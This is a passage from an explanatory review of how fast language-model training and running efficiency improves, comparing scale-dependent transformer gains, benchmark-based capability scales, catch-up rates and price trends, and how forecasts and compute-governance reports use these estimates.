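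Some innovations were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues used other studies' estimates: 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3-fold for better training data and 1.6-fold for better tokenisers. Multiplying these by 7.9 gives 76-fold, about 1/290 of 22,000. Even 76 may be too high, because multiplying separate estimates didn't work for the other components.

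### Transformers and LSTMs at different scales

The gap could close if some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same collection of web text. They set the irreducible loss to 1.9 and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each design reached with a given amount of compute:

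L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α)

| Design | A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

The larger exponent means that a transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To find the compute an LSTM would need to match an early transformer trained with compute C, set the two losses equal and solve for the LSTM's compute. Dividing the answer by C gives the transformer's gain:

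gain = (A_LSTM/A_T)^(1/α_LSTM) × C^(α_T/α_LSTM − 1)

The exponent on C is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or 0.33, so each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain. The rounded constants give these approximate values:

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | LSTM's compute for the same loss (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 6 × 10¹⁵ | 6-fold |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 30-fold |
| 10²⁰ | 3 × 10²² | 300-fold |
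| 1.3 × 10²² | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1,400-fold |

Only the first row lies within the range that the experiments covered for both designs. According to Epoch AI's newsletter essay, the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP.

### Reconstructing eleven years of progress

Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 compute budget, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. Because the individual gains multiply, they calculated each one's share of the total on a logarithmic scale.

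| Change | Gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with compute divided as Kaplan and colleagues recommended | 352 | 72% |
| Switch to Hoffmann and colleagues' division of compute | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other innovations, with the same gain at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |

The first two changes save more compute in larger training runs, and together they account for 88 per cent of the total.

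A 3,360-fold gain over eleven years means efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year, doubling every 11 months. The paper reports a 6.5-fold gap with Ho and colleagues, but this compares eleven years of progress with nine. Over the same eleven years, an eight-month doubling time would give a total gain 28 times as large as the reconstruction's. But when progress comes in a few jumps, the average rate depends heavily on the starting date. Both large changes came after 2014, so starting the count in that year would leave the 3,360-fold gain almost unchanged and shorten its doubling time to about 9 months.

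### The change in how developers divided compute

The 3.7-fold gain comes from a calculation rather than an experiment. Gundlach and colleagues took the parameters and tokens that Kaplan and colleagues' rule recommends for a given budget:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

They put these values into Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law and calculated how much less compute the best split between parameters and tokens would need to reach the same loss. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the older rule recommends about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The saving is close to zero around 10¹⁹ FLOP and grows at larger budgets, because the older rule puts most additional compute into parameters.

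The calculation uses the published constants of Hoffmann and colleagues' law. With Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants, the saving from the new division of compute falls from 3.7-fold to about 2.4-fold. The total of 3,360 would hardly change, because the fitted curves already determine the combined gain from replacing an LSTM with a transformer and dividing compute well. The transformer would account for more of that gain.

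Ho and colleagues' smaller estimates, 1.25-fold at GPT-2's scale and 1.6-fold at PaLM's, come from comparing the lowest losses predicted by two different scaling laws instead of putting both recommendations into one law. Developers also didn't follow the older rule exactly. For PaLM's compute, the rule gives about 2.3 trillion parameters and 180 billion tokens, but Google used 540 billion parameters and about 780 billion tokens. With the published constants, the saving would be about 26-fold over the older rule and 3.6-fold over the split Google actually used. The corrected constants reduce the latter to 1.7-fold, close to Ho and colleagues' figure. The historical gain from this change at PaLM's scale was therefore probably much smaller than a comparison with the older rule implies.

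### How much rests on extrapolation

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho describes the study as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The extrapolation is even longer for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, an LSTM would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP according to the fitted curves, over eight orders of magnitude more than the largest LSTM run used.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total gain changes when the difference between the LSTM's and transformer's exponents is 25 per cent larger or smaller. If the curves still pass through the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranges from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, or doubling times of about 15 and 9 months over eleven years. With A fixed instead, the range is 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The first range is more informative because changing the exponent with A fixed also changes the predicted losses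 at scales where the researchers had measured them.

The statistical error in the exponents is at most 0.001, much less than 25 per cent of the difference. Tuning is a bigger worry, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings at each size might give LSTMs a steeper curve and shrink the transformer's advantage. The experiments also used sequences of only 128 tokens. Longer ones might increase that advantage, since transformers may make better use of distant text.

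In an earlier abstract, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, Gundlach and colleagues put the total for the same period at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. Scale-dependent changes accounted for close to 90 per cent of that total too. The evidence that a few changes dominate the total is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

### Which innovations need large amounts of compute?

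Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They surveyed published results and classified innovations as compute-independent if they bring similar gains at low and high compute, or compute-dependent if they help a lot at high compute but help little or do harm at low compute.

| Innovation | Estimated gain | Classification |
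|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 20 to 50-fold | dependent |
| Mixture of experts | 7 to 11-fold | dependent |
| Sparse attention, in which each token uses only some of the earlier ones | 4.8 to 7-fold | dependent |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.7-fold | independent |
| Layer normalisation | 1.67-fold | independent |

The transformer estimate comes from the translation results in the paper that introduced the design. A transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP beat a system that had used 23 times as much compute (7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP), and a larger one trained with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP matched a system that had used 52 times as much (1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP). The gain was therefore larger in the bigger comparison. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply higher gains at these budgets, about 90-fold and 175-fold. This isn't a clean test, because translation is a different task and the older system in the second comparison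 was an ensemble of several models rather than an LSTM, but it gives no sign that the curves understate the transformer's advantage.

Other estimates in the survey are rougher. The 11-fold figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing the processor hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model, but the two models also differed in hardware and many other methods. Sanderson and colleagues consider the 7-fold figure more reliable because it comes from models matched for compute per token.

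They then ran their own experiments on two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 steps. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the baseline took to reach a given loss by the number the modified model took to reach the same loss.

| Change to the baseline | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
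| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when the model is in use | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues see support for their classification because the two compute-dependent methods went from harmful to roughly neutral. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half. A twofold difference in model size is too small to show whether either pattern continues.

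One of the results is also inconsistent with the definition of the gain. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, below the baseline's 3.542. It must therefore have matched the baseline's final loss within the 50,000 steps, which would make the gain at least 1, but the reported gain is 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention helped at this size, and the case that its benefits grow with scale is stronger than it appears from the table.

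The two studies also use the term "scale dependence" differently. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, an essay by a member of Sanderson's team, describes compute-independent advances as ones whose benefits appear at small scales and "continue or accelerate" at larger ones. By that definition, the transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments would be compute-independent, because it already reduced the compute needed about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues claim only that this saving grows with scale. An invention can therefore be easy to discover in small experiments and still provide most of its benefit in large training runs.

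### What scale dependence does to the time term

The fitted exponents give a sense of how much growth in compute the augmented scaling law could mistake for algorithmic progress. Suppose developers adopt the early transformer and then invent nothing, while compute grows at a rate of g a year. The loss above its irreducible level falls at a rate of α_T × g. If the equation uses a different scaling exponent, β, it will estimate the growth rate of efficiency as:

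r = α_T·g/β − g = g·(α_T/β − 1)

With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, g is 1.41, and the result depends on the exponent:

| Exponent in the equation | Estimated growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.067 (LSTM) | 0.46 | 18 months |
| 0.078 (halfway between) | 0.20 | 42 months |
| 0.089 (early transformer) | 0 | no progress |

If an equation with a single exponent were fitted to both designs, that exponent would probably fall between the designs' own exponents, so the time term would show some progress even after invention had stopped. In this example, the false progress is much slower than the published estimate, so growth in compute after the transformer's arrival can't alone explain an eight-month doubling time.

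The choice of reference algorithm also affects the growth rate when algorithms are compared directly. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Compared with LSTMs, their efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year. Compared with ordinary modern transformers, they are always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Both measurements are correct, but only the first looks like continuing progress. A yearly rate is therefore incomplete without both a reference algorithm and an amount of compute.

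*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a 2026 analysis by the research organisation Forethought, uses earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate the gain from 2017 to 2025. The estimate is 21,400-fold if compute follows its historical growth, but 155-fold if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The doubling times are about 7 and 13 months respectively. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers, without which the doubling time would be far longer.

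The starting date affects the estimated rate here too. Forethought counts all of the transformer's gain from 2017. The Epoch AI essay takes a similar total from the same study but gives a growth rate of 2.23-fold a year, or a doubling time of about 10 months, which implies that it spreads the gain over about twelve years.

The gains from innovations that Gundlach and colleagues treated as constant may also depend on scale. Forethought cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts grew with compute. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought also cites a study in which filtering the training data helped with small amounts of compute but hurt with large ones. A date term would average over all of these effects.

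Growing compute doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely cause.

### Do the original fits contradict the experiments?

Ho and colleagues listed the possibility that gains depend on scale among their reasons for caution. Their finding that drifting exponents contributed little conflicts less with the experiments than it seems to, because they tested for a gradual drift, while Gundlach and colleagues found one large change between designs and hardly any between early and modern transformers. Specification 13, which allows for such a change, predicted better than the preferred model in the corrected results.

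Published losses also make it hard to tell a growing compute saving from a constant one. On Gundlach and colleagues' curves, an early transformer's loss is about 13 per cent lower than an LSTM's at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 16 per cent lower at 10²² FLOP. About 80 per cent of the models with known compute in Ho and colleagues' dataset fall between these budgets. Over this range, the compute saving rises from about 50-fold to over 1,000-fold. Because the percentage difference in loss changes so little, an equation that gives transformers a fixed percentage advantage in loss could fit such data well and still miss most of the growth in the saving.

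The size of the advantage is harder to reconcile with Ho and colleagues' estimate that transformers reduce loss by only 5.4 per cent, less than half of what the curves imply. Their time term may have absorbed some of the effect, since most later models are transformers. Researchers had also tuned many of the published LSTMs carefully for these benchmarks, so the LSTMs in the experiments may have been unusually weak by comparison. In that case, the extrapolated saving of over 1,000-fold would be too high.

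## Do later estimates agree with a doubling time of about eight months?

Later estimates of the rate of improvement range from about threefold to 60-fold a year, or doubling times of roughly eight months to two months. The slowest estimates match the figure from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, but this is weak support for it because the studies measure different things. Some track the compute needed to train a model, and others track the price of running one. Most use scores on tests of ability instead of loss.

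### What the 2024 dataset leaves out

The dataset behind the eight-month figure covers only how well models predict ordinary text, which they learn to do in the main phase of training, called pre-training. Developers now train models further to follow instructions, use tools and reason at length before answering. This post-training can greatly improve a model's answers without lowering its loss on Wikipedia articles. The dataset also ends in 2023, before the switch to reasoning models in late 2024.

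Post-training gains could be large, but there is little evidence on how fast they accumulate. Epoch AI's newsletter essay lists one estimate that individual techniques improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 30 would, and another that early reasoning models brought about a 10-fold gain. The only yearly rate it lists is an informal estimate of threefold from the AI company Anthropic, which gave no reasoning. Companies publish too little about the compute they spend on post-training for outsiders to work out a trend.

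### Placing models on one capability scale

Benchmark scores reflect post-training, but most benchmarks are useful only for a year or two before the best models score close to 100 per cent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They fitted this equation:

score = σ(a_b(θ_m − d_b))

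Here θ_m is the capability of model m, d_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and a_b sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the S-shaped curve from Erdil and Besiroglu's image study, so a model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. If a_b is 2, a model scores 88 per cent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 12 per cent when it is one unit below.

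Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their tests. To strengthen these links, the researchers dropped models with fewer than four scores. They also had to fix the scale, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. They gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

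This step uses neither dates nor compute, so it doesn't assume any rate of progress. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Larger training runs and better methods both contributed to that rise.

### From capability to compute savings

To separate the two, Ho, Denain and colleagues related capability to training compute C:

θ_m = k·ln C_m + q_m

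The constant k is the effect of compute, and q_m is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If q rises by Δq in a year, matching an old capability takes e^(Δq/k) times less compute.

They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. From each family, they used four models that shared a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, so doubling compute adds 0.116 units of capability. They then calculated q for the models that had set capability records, leaving out distilled ones, and fitted a line to q against release date. The line rose by 0.297 a year, equal to the gain from 2.55 doublings of compute. That is about a sixfold gain each year, or a doubling time of 4.7 months.

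Estimating k within model families avoids part of the problem that Whitfill identified, because differences between developers can't distort the estimate. But the calculation then applies a k estimated from Meta's models to other developers' models, and the result depends heavily on which family is used to estimate k.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Gain per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
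| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The paper's overall range of 1 to 50 times a year runs from the bottom of the lowest family's interval to the top of the highest, so it isn't a confidence interval for the sixfold estimate. Each family's interval treats k as known, although k was estimated from only four models. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. The other two families give doubling times of five to six months.

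An alternative version resembles the augmented scaling law more closely, because it estimates the effects of compute and date together:

θ_m = k·ln C_m + b(Y − Y₀)

This gave a 20-fold gain per year, with an interval of 7 to 40. The fitted b of 0.37 implies that k is about 0.12. When the researchers instead estimated k from all the models without a date term, it rose to 0.22 and the gain fell to 2.7-fold per year, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. The corresponding doubling time is 8.4 months, the closest match to the 2024 study. But they expect this version to understate progress, because without a date term the estimated effect of compute includes some of the benefit of better methods.

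All these versions assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues say the saving might grow faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹, but they had too few leading models of widely different sizes to test this.

Progress may also have sped up since 2023, in which case both studies could be right about their own periods. When the researchers allowed one break in the capability trend, the best fit placed the break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence of faster algorithmic progress, because the trend includes growth in compute and the method detected an acceleration in 38 per cent of simulations that had none.

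### Average progress and catching up

Mertens and colleagues measured average progress across the industry. Their equation for MMLU-Pro scores has a separate constant for each of three release periods instead of a yearly time term. Between the first period, which ends in September 2023, and the last, which starts in July 2024, the compute needed for a given score fell 7.5-fold. The midpoints of these two periods are about 19.5 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year, or a doubling time of 6.7 months.

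The least compute used to reach a given score fell much faster than the average. Among major developers' models, the least compute used to reach a score of 15 per cent, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold over the period covered by the dataset. When small developers are included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated this second kind of progress. The capability measure was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and the compute figures came from Epoch AI's database. The method has three steps:

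1. Choose a score and find the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it.
2. Keep each model that used less training compute than every earlier one on the list.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date.

Each score has its own line, with no shared equation or time term. The slopes ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold gains a year. Scher averaged them on a logarithmic scale, with subjective weights that favoured scores with more data, and got 57-fold a year, rounded to 60, which is a doubling time of about two months. The median slope was 16-fold a year, a doubling time of about three months.

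The rate is faster partly because a developer who is catching up can learn from the model it wants to match. It can use that model to write training text or distil it into a smaller one, and the compute figure for the new model doesn't include the compute used to train the old one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3 per cent of its training compute. Unlike the 2024 study, Scher includes distilled models, because future developers will have the same help. Including them makes sense for predicting how quickly a capability will spread, but it makes the result a poor guide to how fast the best models would improve with a fixed amount of compute.

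Newer models also use more compute after training, when they generate answers. Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months later and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. But it reasons at length before answering and generates so many more tokens that it costs more to run.

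Some of the speed probably comes from the method. Since only the models that reach each score with the least compute count, one compute estimate that is far too low can determine the whole trend line. Errors of this kind pushed an early version of the result to about 200-fold a year before Scher corrected them. The starting points can be wrong too. GPT-4, which scores 21.5 on the index, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because the data omit weaker models that probably passed the lower marks earlier with less compute.

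Rohin Shah, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected in the comments that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Scher excluded them and still got a weighted rate of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that claim. Shah still considers the method unreliable because the slopes vary widely, but agrees that threefold a year is too low for catching up.

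Scher and Shah made similar forecasts of the least compute that would be needed by 29 September 2026 to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from a year earlier that took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher expected a 20-fold reduction and Shah about 13-fold, both with wide intervals. Scher's general estimate is also a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

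### The price of running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied what it costs to use a model. For each benchmark, they multiplied the number of tokens a model processed by the lowest available price per token, then fitted:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁·logit(score) + β₂·t

The logit stretches scores near 0 and 100 per cent, t is time in years, and β₂ is the yearly change in price for a fixed score. The price data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

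To remove the effect of profit margins, they looked at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to. They also excluded any model that an earlier one had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price of a given score fell 4.6-fold a year. Dividing by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware left a 3.2-fold annual fall, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 6.8. A mathematics benchmark gave 3.3-fold.

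The divisor assumes that the hardware cost of a fixed performance falls by 30 per cent a year. The source that Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would make the divisor 1.3 and the estimate 3.5-fold. The choice of models affects the estimate much more. Including every open-weight model lowers the GPQA-Diamond estimate to 0.85, meaning that a given score became slightly more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues argue that the restricted sample better represents what was possible, because many developers were optimising for speed or other abilities. In the broader sample of models, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA-Diamond scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

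Reducing the compute needed to run a model does not necessarily reduce the compute needed to train it. If a developer halves the parameters and doubles the training data, training takes the same amount of compute, but running the model takes half as much.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about training estimates based on benchmarks. Among the models with the best combinations of price and score, GPQA-Diamond scores improved about half as fast once the equation included the cost of running the test. Neither the *Rosetta Stone* calculation nor Scher's adjusts for this cost, so both estimates of training efficiency may include gains from longer reasoning.

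### Similar figures for different quantities

Several estimates fall between three and four times a year, but the table shows how little they have in common.

| Study | What becomes cheaper | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Training to a given loss | 3.0 times | 7.5 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Training to a given time horizon | 3.5 times | 6.5 months |
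| Mertens and colleagues | Training to a given MMLU-Pro score, on average | about 3.5 times | 6.7 months |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Running a model at a given score | about 3 times | 7.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training to a given capability | 6 times | 4.7 months |
| Scher, median | Catching up with a given score | 16 times | 3 months |

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) compares the eight-month figure with the threefold gain in *The Price of Progress* and a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Byrnes argues that their agreement is a coincidence.

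Byrnes attributes the eight-month trend to the transformer and the Chinchilla rule bringing larger benefits as developers used more compute, an explanation taken from Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with older networks.

Byrnes thinks Amodei's figure may count some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60 to 40 per cent until engineers restore it. Going back to 60 per cent looks like a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But if an analyst has already counted the new chips at full value, multiplying by 1.5 counts the same gain again. Byrnes also thinks running costs fell mainly because companies distilled their best models into small ones.

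Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, total less than 10-fold, or about 30 per cent a year. He checks this against nanochat, a recent open-source project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could come from 6-fold cheaper hardware, an 8-fold gain from better data, a 5-fold gain from better learning algorithms and a 2.5-fold gain from software that uses the hardware more fully.

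Only the data and the learning algorithms reduce the number of operations. Together they reduce it 40-fold, which corresponds to a doubling time of about 16 months. The learning algorithms alone would have a doubling time of three years. The split is a guess about one small model, but it illustrates how much the rate depends on which improvements one counts.

### How reports and forecasts use the estimate

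Other researchers often drop or change the uncertainty in the 2024 estimate when they use it. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper on how AI might surpass human abilities, uses only a single figure for algorithms, 3-fold growth a year. It multiplies this by yearly growth of 1.5-fold from better hardware and 2.5-fold from investment to get 11.25, then rounds down to 10-fold growth in effective compute as a conservative estimate. If algorithms improved 1.4-fold a year, the slow end of the published 90 per cent interval, the product would be about 5. With the sixfold *Rosetta Stone* estimate, which the paper also cites, it would be 22.5.

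The rate also matters for restraining dangerous AI. Governments could require developers to report training runs above a certain amount of compute, or monitor the large computing clusters that such runs need. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that efficiency gains would force governments to keep lowering the threshold, and could eventually let people train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. It gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold gains a year, citing the 2024 study, Ho's essay and Scher.

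That range combines central estimates of different quantities and doesn't include the uncertainty in any of them. A 1,000-fold fall in the compute needed for a dangerous capability would take 6.3 years at the low end, threefold a year, and 1.7 years at the high end, 60-fold a year. For predicting such a fall, the catch-up rate is closer to what governments need to know, if the people they worry about can learn from existing models.

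The intervals that researchers report also differ. Epoch AI's essay gives the 2024 result as threefold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, or doubling times of about 2 to 20 months. This interval is wider than those in the preprint and also differs from the NeurIPS paper's. Ho's best guess in the essay is 10-fold a year with post-training included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

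*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) makes fuller use of the uncertainty. It examines whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers. In its model, this requires that efficiency grow faster than research input and that the share of research tasks AI can do rise fast enough.

Tadepalli pools four earlier estimates of efficiency growth:

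| Estimate | Growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Running costs, from *The Price of Progress* | 1.17 |
| Training language models, from the 2024 preprint | 0.99 |
| Training image models, from Erdil and Besiroglu | 0.92 |
| Innovations whose gains don't depend on scale, from the ablation experiments | 0.09 |

The pooled rate is 0.92, with a range of 0.42 to 2.02. Tadepalli measures research input by the growth of laboratory staff, which was 0.86. The ratio of the two rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. In simulations that varied all the inputs, 49 per cent of the draws produced a self-sustaining acceleration. Uncertainty about efficiency growth accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

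Tadepalli does report an interval with the estimate, but it is the preprint's, 4.5 to 14.3 months around a median of 8.4. Tadepalli also says that the relevant quantity is the efficiency of running models, and uses the training estimates only because data on running costs are limited. If the NeurIPS aggregate replaced the pooled rate, its 7.5-month median would give a ratio of 1.3. The ends of its 90 per cent interval would give 0.4 and 5.7, so we can't tell from the 2024 study alone whether the ratio is above or below the threshold.
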